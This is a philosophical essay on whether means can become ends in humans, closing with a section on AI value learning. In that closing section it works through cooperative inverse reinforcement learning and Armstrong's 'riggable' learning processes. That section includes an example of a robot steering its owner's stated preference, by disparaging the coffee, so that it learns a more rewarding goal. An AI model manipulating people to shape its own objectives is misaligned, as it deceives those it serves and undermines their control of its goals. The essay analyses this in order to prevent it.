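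Mill needed this account because he believed happiness is the only thing worth wanting as an end, but some people clearly want virtue for its own sake. He answered that virtue, like money, can become a part of happiness. A child may first tell the truth to avoid punishment and later hate lying even when nobody would find out.

Association explains how money gets a stored value, but not why the miser's money keeps it. He may be like the silent dog, in that he never spends anything and so never finds out how little he would enjoy what he could buy. Or he may enjoy the money itself when he counts it. If the government announced that his banknotes were no longer legal tender, and he had only wanted security, he should lose interest in the notes and turn his attention to gold. If he went on counting them every evening with the same pleasure, he would have come to want them for their own sake.

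Mill also described habits similar to the rats'. He wrote that a person of settled purpose may keep carrying out his plans after the desire that began them has faded, and that people sometimes want a thing only because they habitually will it. A man who drives to his old office out of habit on his day off doesn't have a terminal value for driving there.

In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport named the broader phenomenon "functional autonomy." He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after becoming rich on land. A craftsman may feel compelled to work carefully long after his income stopped depending on it. Both still want the activity without its original consequence, and the sailor's want has lasted through years without that consequence.

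Allport's term describes these cases without explaining them. Many people do the same job for forty years for the pay and never miss it when they retire, while others love a piece of music the first time they hear it. A theory of how means become ends should explain why this happens to the sailor and not to a clerk who works only for the pay. Part of the explanation must be whether the activity is enjoyable in itself, since sailing offers more to enjoy than bookkeeping.

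The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks these cases show that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares goals with genes, none of which are terminal. Nearly all plants have genes for making chlorophyll. These genes came early, later genes evolved to work with them, and now evolution can hardly replace them without breaking everything that depends on them. Calling them "terminal" and saying that the plant's other genes are there to pass them on would still make some correct predictions, because the other genes do tend to evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

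Ngo believes human goals develop similarly. Children start with a few wants and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. He would therefore describe a person's goals by saying which other goals each one has power over and how easy it is to replace, without calling any terminal.

One reader compared the process to a company. The founders hire people to help, those people hire others, and after a while it is hard to fire anyone. The reader asked whether the founders would press a button that kept the company serving its original purpose forever, if doing so had no downside for them. Ngo thinks no such button is available, because a new goal always gains some influence over the other goals, just as new employees always have some effect on a company's culture.

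Ngo is right that an early goal needn't be terminal and that a person's later goals can be richer than the ones they grew out of. But a goal can be hard to replace even if a person wants it only as a means to something else. Almost everything an ordinary family does depends on money, and giving it up would disrupt their lives as badly as losing chlorophyll would disrupt a plant. They would still throw their banknotes away if shops stopped accepting them. Ngo's description leaves out what an agent wants a goal for, which Adams and Dickinson's experiment tests.

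### Reward as evidence

So far, experience has changed people's wants. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on AI, propose that experience often teaches people what their values already were. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but I tried it and it was disappointing," as if they had held a false belief about themselves. Wentworth and Lorell think that the brain really does form beliefs about something it represents as "my values." Its evidence is reward, the signal that strengthens or weakens whatever led to it. (Programmers use a signal of the same name to train artificial systems.)

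Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries it and enjoys it, so he raises his estimate of how much he values it. Then someone tells him he is eating ant larvae, and he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When he hears that the dish is healthy, he raises his estimate again because he already believes he values health, though he feels no pleasure this time. Finally, he reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. His disgust may come from this aversion and be weak evidence about his values, so he reverses part of the reduction he made out of disgust.

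Lorell explains the last step with the example of a wet sidewalk. Suppose there was a 0.3 chance that it rained last night and an independent 0.3 chance that the sprinkler was on, and that either would wet the sidewalk. The chance that at least one of these happened is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.51$. If you see the sidewalk is wet, the probability of rain rises to $0.3/0.51$, about 0.59. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.3, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. In the same way, the automatic aversion accounts for the disgust.

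One reader objected that the man learned what escamoles taste like, not something about his values. The reader compared asking whether he "always liked" the dish to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. The reader also thought that a teenager who is sure of the highest purpose of life, and finds this embarrassing ten years later, has changed his values rather than discovered what they always were, just as wine becomes something new when it matures in a barrel.

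The objection is convincing about the first taste, because a man who learns what a dish tastes like seems to learn about the dish, just as the brother who learned that penicillin might not work learned about penicillin. It is less convincing about the automatic aversion. When the man discovers why ants disgust him, he has a reason to give his disgust less weight, even though he has learned nothing about the dish's taste or ingredients. At least some of what people learn in this way is about themselves.

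In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell try to explain what these beliefs are about. Nobody can meet Harry Potter, but readers can discover things about him because the books describe him consistently. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that a consistent set of values gives a short description of the rewards in his brain. If the best description uses one set for his youth and another for his old age, his values have changed. Pregnancy and aging can both change a person's values. But suppose a man thinks he wants power no matter what he has to do to get it, and then feels squeamish about mistreating a colleague. If he would have been equally squeamish at any earlier time, his values stayed the same and he was wrong about them.

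A reader tested this on the salt-deprived rats and suggested that they had always valued a balanced body. A model along these lines appears in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which includes a drive that depends on how far the body is from its balance. Say that balance is 10 units of sodium, that a squirt of salt adds 3, and that the reward is the reduction in the distance from balance:

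$$\text{normal rat: } |10-10| - |10-13| = -3 \qquad\qquad \text{deprived rat: } |10-4| - |10-7| = +3$$

Wentworth and Lorell accept that, by their standard, the rat's values probably haven't changed, because one unchanging rule gives both rewards. But that rule describes what the rat's body does, which doesn't show that the rat wants salt as a means to balance. For that, the rat would have to believe that salt restores balance, and these rats had no chance to learn this because they had never been short of salt before. On the definition used here, a rat wants salt for its own sake only when it is deprived of salt. An animal's terminal values can thus change while a short description of its rewards stays the same.

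Another reader raised a more damaging problem. A woman who loves singing falls ill, and singing feels meaningless to her. She might decide that the illness has distorted her rewards and that she values singing as much as ever, or that what she values is singing while healthy. Both descriptions fit every reward she has had. Wentworth and Lorell would treat a drug rush as an error, comparing it to half of a television screen turning blue, which viewers attribute to the television rather than the program. Viewers can check by watching the program on another television, but nobody has a second set of rewards to check the first against. One commenter also pointed out that some drug users say the drug is wonderful and they want more of it.

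Wentworth answered that uncertainty of this kind is normal in science. If physicists treat temperature as a hidden quantity that makes some molecular speeds more probable than others, they can't calculate the exact temperature of a gas even from the speeds of all its molecules. A little uncertainty always remains, but temperature is still a useful concept. Similarly, two people with the same rewards may reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different priors.

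The comparison understates the problem. Two physicists who start with different guesses about the temperature will end up very close together once they have measured enough molecules, but two drug users may not. Suppose one thinks a rush is much more probable if he truly values the drug than if he doesn't, so a few rushes convince him that he does. The other thinks the drug would cause a rush in anyone, whatever he valued, so no number of rushes changes his mind. They disagree about what the evidence means, as the brother and his enemy would have if one of them had believed that the laboratory had switched its labels. Someone could check the labels, but if nothing about the two men's brains settles which rewards are errors, there may be no fact about whether they value the drug.

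The theory is still partly useful, because most of a person's rewards are not like drug rushes. A man who has enjoyed his friends' company for thirty years, whether sick or well, has good evidence that he values it. But the theory explains less about where such values come from. One commenter imagined a child who grows up among hard-working, puritanical friends and learns to feel good about doing his duty. If his parents had loved science, he might have learned to feel good about solving puzzles instead. In either life, his rewards would fit a consistent set of values, and he could learn about those values by noticing what he enjoyed. But his upbringing would have given him different values, largely through what he saw, heard and understood.

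## People who reason about what to live for

The child who grew up among puritans didn't choose to care about duty. But adults sometimes look for something to care about, and think hard about what it should be. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason concerns the choice of means, and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* uses "Humean" for the similar thesis that finding suitable means to one's ends is the only kind of practical rationality.

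Several philosophers have given examples of people who reason their way to something they want for its own sake. A Humean can reply to each example that the person had a deeper value all along, such as wanting a meaningful life, and only worked out how to satisfy it. If so, the new want should fade once it stops serving the deeper value, just as a man who wants a box for the chocolate inside loses interest when he finds it empty.

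### Kate becomes a surgeon

In *Choosing Ends*, a revision of a 1994 paper, Schmidtz (2008) describes a teenager named Kate who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides that surgery would give her the career she is looking for, goes to medical school, and comes to want to be a surgeon for its own sake.

Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves such an end by coming to have other ends. Settling on a career and finding someone to love are both examples.

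The obvious objection, following the anonymous commenter, is that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, she wants it for what it leads to, so it isn't a terminal value. Schmidtz replies that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. He may have nurtured his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a university. If he could write only for that reason, he would have no desire to write after he retired, which is possible but not logically necessary.

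Whether an end is terminal therefore depends on why a person pursues it now, not on why she acquired it. Kate reasoned from another value and a belief about means, but she concluded that she should become devoted to surgery. Reaching that conclusion didn't make her devoted. Becoming devoted took years of training and habit. Once she has the devotion, it doesn't rest on the earlier inference, so the derivation reading holds for her. The origin reading does not hold, because her deliberation helped cause the devotion.

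Her case also counts against the revision reading, since she had grounds for acquiring a terminal value. But these grounds were about what the value would do for her. Suppose a billionaire offers a prize to anyone who believes the Earth is flat. The prize is a reason to acquire the belief, if anyone can, but it isn't evidence that the Earth is flat. Similarly, Kate's need for a career doesn't show that surgery is worth wanting. Schmidtz accepts this limit, saying that he has shown how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". A Humean can therefore retreat to the narrower claim that nobody has the kind of grounds for a terminal value that evidence gives for a belief.

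Evidence helps Kate choose between ends. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so the guitar will never satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. Schmidtz also imagines Bob, who thinks being high is good in itself but can foresee that drugs would make him care less about everything else. Even complete satisfaction can be misleading, since a chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because he has lost the capacity to find anything else important. Schmidtz offers no formula for weighing such facts. If no option stands out, Kate may have to pick one and hope to grow into it.

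### The husband she can't replace

The Humean reply is that Kate still has a more general version of her teenage want. She wants things to live for, and surgery is one of them. Schmidtz agrees that this want may persist, because a person could usually have more to live for, but he doesn't think it explains her devotion to particular things. Suppose Kate marries and her husband dies. If she had loved him only as a way of having someone to live for, she should now stop loving him and look for someone else. She used to say that there were plenty of other people she could love, but she can't simply go back to seeing things that way.

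A widow may do things for her husband's sake that she has never done before, such as finishing the book he was writing. This takes planning, and she judges each plan by whether it would help the book. A Humean might answer that her love is a habit that has outlived its purpose, as lever pressing was for some of the rats, but those rats repeated an old movement when they saw a familiar lever. Her wish for someone to live for explains why she looked for a husband, but not why she is working on his book now.

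The Humean could add that she finishes the book for the satisfaction it gives her. Schmidtz discusses a similar argument from people who think that all behavior is selfish. They say that an anonymous donor gives for the sake of a pleasant feeling. But they could call Scrooge selfish whether or not he bought Bob Cratchit a turkey, so their theory makes no predictions. And if the pleasant feeling is real, it depends on caring about other people. A man who helps a woman across the street wouldn't be glad that she is safe if he didn't care what happened to her.

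Schmidtz suggests that Kate's reasons started with the wish to survive, which most people simply have. This wish weakens in people who have nothing to live for, so anyone who wants to survive has a reason to find something to live for. Acquiring her terminal values helped Kate to survive. Now that she has her patients and her husband, she also wants to survive for their sake, and surviving helps her to pursue those values.

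This is a circle, but it avoids the problem with the man who wanted health for work, work for money and money for health. Kate wants her patients to recover for its own sake, so not everything in her circle is valued only as a means to something else. Schmidtz compares the original wish to survive to a launching pad, because it starts the process and is then left behind. Losing that wish is compatible with Hume's regress, which doesn't require any terminal value to be permanent. Schmidtz also concedes that the process needs some desire to start from, which supports the narrower origin reading about a creature's first values.

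### Making a vague end specific

Other philosophers think that people can reason about an end they already have by working out what it consists of. David Wiggins, in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975), describes a person who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting vacation. His problem is usually that he doesn't yet know what would count as one, not how to get it. Aurel Kolnai had argued in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962) that people who seem to be comparing means are often weighing their ends against each other.

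Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) develops these ideas into a theory. Eugene Garver's review of the book gives two examples. In one, a person wants to be a doctor, but the more she sees of medicine, the better law school looks. In the other, someone first wants his country to be secure, then considers what he himself can do about it, and comes to want to act courageously for its own sake.

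The Humean reply works well for the future lawyer. She may have wanted interesting work all along and learned that medicine wouldn't provide it, in which case medicine was only a means. The reply works less well for the patriot. If he valued courage only as a means to security, he should see no point in it once the war is certainly lost. If he still thinks it matters whether he holds his post bravely, he has acquired a value that his desire for security doesn't explain.

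Schmidtz doubts that making an end specific is a way of deliberating about it, since a man can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. But many ends are much vaguer than wearing a suit. Suppose a woman values honesty and has always taken it to mean not saying anything false. She sells her car, answers every question truthfully, and later realizes that the buyer went home believing it had never been in an accident. She decides that she was dishonest, and from then on she wants to leave people with true beliefs, whether or not they ask the right questions.

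A Humean can say that she discovered what she had valued all along. This would be right if her original value already favored the new interpretation, for example if she had objected to lying only because it leaves people with false beliefs. But another woman with the same original value might have decided that buyers are responsible for asking. If nothing in the original value favored either conclusion, each woman added something to it.

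The same applies to the values of children. Suppose two brothers both hate violence. One becomes a police officer because he thinks a strong state prevents fighting. The other becomes a pacifist, and would refuse to fight even in a war he knew would prevent a bloodier one. They no longer differ only about the facts, since the officer wants there to be less violence and the pacifist wants not to be violent himself. If the brothers could have turned out the other way around, given different friends or books, their childhood values didn't determine their adult ones. That is a reason to doubt that each had his adult value in a latent form as a child.

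Richardson also thinks people can revise an end because it fits badly with their other ends. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that choosing rationally between conflicting ends requires a common measure, which would turn each end into a way of getting more of a single good. According to Garver, Richardson replies that Sidgwick confuses how general a judgment is with how much authority it has. A mother may be much more certain that she must not miss her son's operation than of any theory of the good life.

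This is also a good answer to the Humean, who assumes that a general value such as "a meaningful life" must lie beneath a particular one such as the mother's wish to be with her son. If her idea of a meaningful life implied that she should go to a conference instead, she might change that general idea and keep her concern for her son.

But a good fit between ends isn't enough to make them reasonable. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a Vanderbilt University dissertation, warns that the most coherent set of goals may change radically when circumstances change only slightly. A man who always adopted the best-fitting set might be devoted to teaching in May and to sailing in June. Richardson doesn't give a rule for when to stop revising. He thinks deliberation doesn't have to end at any particular principle, and that it is up to the person deliberating to close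 the question.

### What the traveler learns

People can also find out from experience what matters to them. Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that they do this much as they learn general facts from particular cases. Pollock reaches a similar view in *Evaluative Cognition* by asking how any thinking agent, human or artificial, could store its values.

It couldn't store a ranking of every possible situation. Pollock estimates that if just 150 simple features of the world mattered to an agent, the ranking would need at least $2^{300}$ entries, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. It is far more efficient to store a number for each feature and add them up:

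$$V(P \text{ and } Q) = V(P) + V(Q)$$

This takes only about 300 entries, plus some for exceptions. For example, vanilla ice cream is worth less right after a dill pickle, so the agent needs a separate entry for that combination.

Pollock argues that these numbers can't all be innate. An agent that values democracy needs a concept of democracy, which it can hardly have without knowing a lot about the world. If a designer built in all this knowledge, the agent would fail in any world that didn't match it. A versatile agent must therefore acquire many of its stored values as it learns, and Pollock concludes that some kind of rational cognition must produce them.

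This sounds like a direct contradiction of the anonymous commenter, but it depends on whether the stored values are terminal. Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she finally does, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and crowds of strangers speaking other languages frighten her. She may go on saying for years that she likes travel before she notices that she never enjoys it. Pollock thinks that both her desire and her belief that she likes travel answer to something more basic, which he calls situation-liking. This is a feeling of satisfaction with how things are at the moment. The value she should store for a feature $S$ is the total change in satisfaction that she can expect $S$ to cause:

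$$EV(S) = E\left[\int \Delta \ell(t)\,dt \;\middle|\; S\right]$$

Here $\Delta \ell(t)$ is the difference $S$ makes to her satisfaction at time $t$. Suppose a trip lowers her satisfaction by 2 units for the ten hours she spends on planes and raises it by 3 for the five hours she spends looking at beautiful buildings. The trip is then worth $-20 + 15 = -5$, however much she looked forward to it.

So Pollock's theory is a detailed version of the Humean reply. The stored values are estimates of what will bring satisfaction, much like the rat's stored value for the lever, and satisfaction is the deeper value. This explains the traveler well. Once she notices that she doesn't enjoy travel, she has no reason to keep wanting it.

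Pollock's account explains another of his examples much less well. In it, a physicist wants to construct a unified theory of physics, which is beyond his ability. The philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine" could make him believe that he had succeeded, and he would be perfectly content. Pollock says that this is no reason to enter the machine, because the physicist wants to construct the theory and not just to think he has. Pollock therefore amends his account so that what counts is how satisfied the agent would be if he knew all the relevant facts about his situation.

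The amendment gives the right answer, but it weakens the Humean reply. If the physicist learned that he was in the machine, he would be dissatisfied because he wanted to construct the theory and hadn't. Since his dissatisfaction depends on his wanting to construct the theory, a wish for satisfaction can't fully explain why he wants to construct it. Millgram avoids this problem by treating pleasure as a sign of what is worth wanting instead of as the goal. On this view, the physicist gains nothing by tampering with his feelings, just as a woman who wants to lose weight gains nothing by tampering with her scale.

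Satisfaction is also less constant than the reply suggests. On Pollock's account, an infant's satisfaction depends mostly on bodily states such as hunger and pain, and conditioning later makes it depend on beliefs too. An adult may be miserable because of an election. If she has always wanted satisfaction, that is true only because what satisfies her has changed.

### A student who wants to love music

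Kate's reasons for becoming a surgeon were about what a career would do for her, but Agnes Callard describes people whose reasons seem to be about the thing they are trying to value. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she contrasts two changes in her own life. She was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, where every meal included meat. She valued being a good guest, so she decided to eat the meat and to try to enjoy it. Her concern for hospitality stayed fixed, and she used it to decide what else to change, as the Humean would expect. Callard calls this self-cultivation.

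The other change was her decision to study for a doctorate in classics. If someone had asked her what she hoped to gain, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She could see something good in the work but not what it was, and she set out to learn to see it. She translated thousands of pages and wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus. In time, she felt grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts for centuries, and responsible for passing the texts on. Callard calls this kind of change aspiration.

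The main example in Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is a student who takes a music class because she wants to love music more than she does. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. A classmate who is there for an easy grade might do the same. If the teacher offered them full marks for skipping the listening, the classmate would accept, but the first student would refuse because she uses the chocolate only to help herself listen.

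Callard thinks that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully appreciate. According to Callard's earlier chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), such a person knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. A book review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for what they are doing, only intellectual respect for it. Real beginners usually enjoy something already. A student who loves one Schubert song and wants to hear what her teacher hears in the others doesn't need an unusual kind of reason to keep listening.

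The Humean will say that Callard wanted a fulfilling life and the student wants pleasure. A wish for fulfillment explains why Callard was looking for something new. But she says that any fulfillment she could imagine getting from classics was very different from the kind she had already experienced, so she couldn't judge from past experience how classics would compare with, say, law. She later left classics, after a career she calls "brief and doomed", but that doesn't show whether the Humean is right. She may have left because it wasn't fulfilling enough, or because she came to value something else more.

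The student's boredom is better evidence. If she were only estimating how much pleasure music gives her, a dull hour with a symphony should lower her estimate. Instead, she may decide that she listened badly and try again. The Humean can answer that the student expects more pleasure later, which is often true. But she might still believe the symphony is great after concluding that she will never enjoy it.

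A more serious difficulty for Callard is that a recruit to a cult may also feel that he only dimly sees the value of its teachings, work hard to see it better, and feel it dawning on him. Callard says she simply assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, so her account describes what learning a value would be like but doesn't tell us how to distinguish it from indoctrination. To refute the Humean's narrower claim, she would need to show that the student's experience is evidence that music is worth loving, and that the recruit's isn't evidence for the teachings.

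### Choosing to become someone else

Sometimes a person can't get even a partial view of the new value in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that they love it but that you can't understand what it is like until you are one. You can't work out the expected utility by imagining the experience, and the change would also alter what you care about. Paul thinks the choice to have a first child is similar. She suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover the new life and the preferences that come with it.

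If satisfaction were everyone's deeper value, the reports from your friends, who are all delighted, should settle the question. But you might refuse because you don't want to be a creature that drinks blood, even though you are sure you wouldn't mind once you were one. The Humean reply would explain the choice of someone who accepted because of the reports, but not yours.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, asks which values should count in such a choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the blog Open for Debate, he proposes that a person should decide as if for a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She may give her present values somewhat more weight than those of her other selves.

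Suppose a woman now values staying childless at 10 and being a parent at 4, but would value being a parent at 18 if she became one. If $w$ is the weight she gives to her present self, and we leave out her past selves, being a parent is worth

$$4w + 18(1 - w) = 18 - 14w$$

With equal weights, this is 11, so she should have the child. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.6, it is 9.6, so she shouldn't. Pettigrew accepts that his view leaves the exact weights open. His view also requires a common scale for the two selves, which is as hard to find as a common scale for two people.

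Either way, reasoning can lead her to do something she knows will change her terminal values, but the change itself may have another cause. She might come to love her child because of hormones and sleepless nights, whatever she had concluded beforehand. The years before the decision are more interesting for the origin reading. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* explains that, on Callard's view, people become parents gradually rather than in a single leap. They imagine having children, learn about it, and watch or play with other people's children to see what being a parent would be like. If some of them come to want a child for its own sake in this way, watching and imagining are part of the cause.

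### Could a deeper value explain every case?

There is also a general argument that human values must change. People have limited minds and begin life knowing little about the world, so they keep meeting things they have never thought about. Before reliable contraceptives or spacecraft existed, few people had any attitude to the questions these raised about family life or settling other planets. If a child already had every value she would ever hold, her mind would have to represent all these things in advance.

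This is a good argument against fixed values for particular things, but it doesn't refute the Humean. A single general value can apply to things nobody has thought of. A man who wants only pleasure needs no innate opinion about jazz. When he first hears it, he can find out whether he enjoys it and value it accordingly, just as the brother with a fixed utility function could value a new antibiotic once he learned it would save his sister.

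A value general enough to cover everything a person does predicts very little. If we know only that a man wants pleasure, we can't tell whether he will come to love jazz or poetry, or why. If he gives up jazz for poetry, we can say that poetry pleases him more, and if he sticks with jazz through years of frustration, we can say that he enjoys the struggle. Someone defending this kind of account can always appeal to a more general value, explaining a love of chocolate by a love of tasty food, and that by a love of pleasure, until no behavior could count against the account.

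Some people apply the same reasoning to themselves. Suppose a man has held freedom sacred since his youth, and arguments convince him that social order also matters for its own sake, even when it limits freedom. He may conclude that freedom was never one of his terminal values, because an argument could sway him. But if no value that an argument can change counts as terminal, the revision reading is true by definition and we learn nothing about him from it, which was also the problem with Tyler's claim about animals.

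The reply is worth taking seriously when the Humean names the deeper value beforehand and says what would happen if the new want stopped serving it. The future lawyer and the traveler pass this test, because each gives up what she wanted when it disappoints her. Kate's love for her husband and the physicist's wish to construct his theory don't pass. To explain these, the Humean would have to find a deeper value that Kate, now widowed, still serves by finishing the book, and one that the physicist would betray by entering the machine. The most obvious candidates are her husband's good and the truth about physics, which are hardly deeper than the wants they are supposed to explain.

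## A machine that learns which goal to serve

A Humean who explains Kate's devotion to surgery by a deeper value has to guess what that value is. A machine's builder can write the deeper value into it and let the machine find out what the value requires. This is the idea behind value learning, in which a machine starts out uncertain which utility function it should serve and learns about it from evidence.

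The AI researcher Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed such a design because he thought that a machine built to collect reward might collect it in ways that its designers didn't want. An agent with one fixed utility function $U$ scores an action by its expected utility, $\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$, as the brother did with the penicillin. Here each outcome $h$ is a complete history, a record of everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. Dewey replaces $U$ with "a pool of possible utility functions", in the words that the LessWrong entry *value learning* quotes, and the agent weights each of them by its probability:

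$$EU(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

To score a possible future, the agent works out how probable each utility function would be if that future came about. It then averages the utilities these functions assign to that future, weighted by those probabilities.

The designers have to supply $P(U \mid h)$, the rule that turns a history into probabilities for utility functions. The agent can't learn this rule from observation, because it needs the rule to learn anything about its goal from what it observes. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, a chess-playing agent doesn't know at first which positions have high utility. It starts with a prior over utility functions and treats the rewards it observes as evidence about which one is right, much as Wentworth and Lorell think the human brain does.

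### A robot that doesn't want coffee

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Programmers already had methods for inferring what people want from what they do. A robot that used one of these methods in the morning would learn that people want coffee. But "we don't want the robot to want coffee!", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write. The robot's objective should always be to get the person what she wants, and it should get better at this as it learns what that is.

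At the start of the game, chance picks a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants, and it stays fixed throughout. She can see $\theta$, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same payoff, which depends on $\theta$. This shared payoff gives the robot a reason to learn what she wants and gives her a reason to teach it, so nobody has to program either motive separately. To play its part in the best joint strategy, the robot only needs to track the current state and its posterior over $\theta$.

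Teaching the robot can lead the person to act in ways that would otherwise look like mistakes. Suppose she values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and she ignores the robot, she should make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that she cares mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

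She should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. With 51 of each, she has 51 units of value whatever $\theta$ is. With 92 staples, she has $92(1-\theta)$, which is less than 51 when $\theta$ is above 41/92. The upper limit comes from the same calculation for paperclips.

The robot's inference depends on an assumption about how well the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the robot can't get this assumption from her behavior. In simulations, a robot learning to navigate a grid did best when it assumed that the person chose fairly well but not perfectly. If a robot assumes her choices are random, it learns nothing from them, and if it assumes they are perfect, it can't tell apart the many values of $\theta$ that would make the same route best.

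### Did the robot learn a goal?

A household robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting tea and 0.4 to her wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot can ask her, and she will answer truthfully, but the interruption subtracts 0.1.

$$EU(\text{guess tea}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

$$EU(\text{ask}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

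So the robot asks. If it had been 95% sure she wanted tea, it would have made tea without asking, since 0.95 is more than 0.9.

If she says "coffee", the robot's probability that she wants coffee rises from 0.4 to 1. That probability is an ordinary belief about a fact, like the brother's belief about the strain of bacteria. The rule that coffee is worth 1 if she wants coffee was in the program before she spoke, and her answer didn't change it.

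Dewey's formula has the same structure. Its inner sum depends only on the history, so we can treat it as a single function:

$$U^{*}(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h) \qquad\qquad EU(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, U^{*}(h)$$

The second equation is the formula for an agent with one fixed utility function, $U^{*}$. A participant in the forum discussion *value learners and wireheading* nevertheless describes Dewey's agent as having "a mutable value system".

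This algebra only shows that two descriptions lead to the same choices, as the descriptions of Clara and Dora did, so it doesn't settle whether the robot learned a final goal. A more useful test is that the robot would stop making coffee if its owner stopped wanting it, which shows that it doesn't want to make coffee regardless of her taste. But making coffee isn't exactly a means, either. Giving coffee to someone who wants it is a case of giving her what she wants, just as saving the child in the burning house was a case of keeping children safe. The robot's final goal is to give its owner what she wants, and it learned what that goal covers this morning.

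Suppose a robot instead copied its owner's wants. It heard her answer, gave coffee a utility of 1 from then on, and deleted the rule about finding out what she wants. It would go on making coffee after she had switched to tea. Its final goal would have come from interpreting what she said, so the origin reading would be false of it. But this robot would itself want coffee, which is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to avoid.

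Near the beginning, the paper describes its robot as having a fixed objective, but at the end it says the best solution is "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". These statements are compatible if a specific purpose is something like making coffee, because the general purpose of serving the person is in the machine from the start.

### Steering the answer

So far, the robot has had no reason to influence what its owner says. Now suppose that asking is free, and that tea is worth 1 when she wants it but coffee is worth only 0.5 when she wants that, perhaps because the robot makes bad coffee. If it asks neutrally, it can expect $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. But it could also steer her, for example by remarking that the coffee smells stale, so that she always says "tea". The value of doing this depends on the rule that links her answer to the robot's goal:

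| | Ask neutrally | Steer her to say "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is whatever she says | 0.8 | 1 |
| The goal is the taste she already has | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Under the first rule, her steered answer makes tea the right drink, so the robot is certain to get 1. Under the second, the robot learns nothing from a steered answer, because she would have said "tea" whatever her taste was. The robot keeps its original guess, which is worth 0.6.

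*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents with a motive to influence the values they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. Its reward functions serve the same purpose as Dewey's utility functions.

A learning process $\rho$ is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its goal only by learning facts about its environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives each utility function a probability in each possible environment $\mu$, such that for every history:

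$$P(U \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(U \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which utility function it will end up with. Let $\pi$ be a policy, a complete plan for choosing actions. Then the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h, \rho)\, U$$

must be the same for every $\pi$, and it must stay the same for every way of continuing from any point the agent reaches. If the robot's goal is whatever its owner says, the process is riggable. The average is 0.6 tea and 0.4 coffee if the robot asks neutrally, and all tea if it steers her.

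Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect to shift their belief about a fact in a chosen direction by choosing how to investigate it. If the goal is the taste she already has, the robot's probability for tea starts at 0.6. A neutral question will move it to 1 with probability 0.6 or to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.6. A steered question leaves it at 0.6.

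But an unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends:

| What the child expects | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
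| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Riggable |

In the middle case, the two careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the average doesn't change. But suppose the mother would in fact say banking and the father medicine. Then the right career depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the parents determines it.

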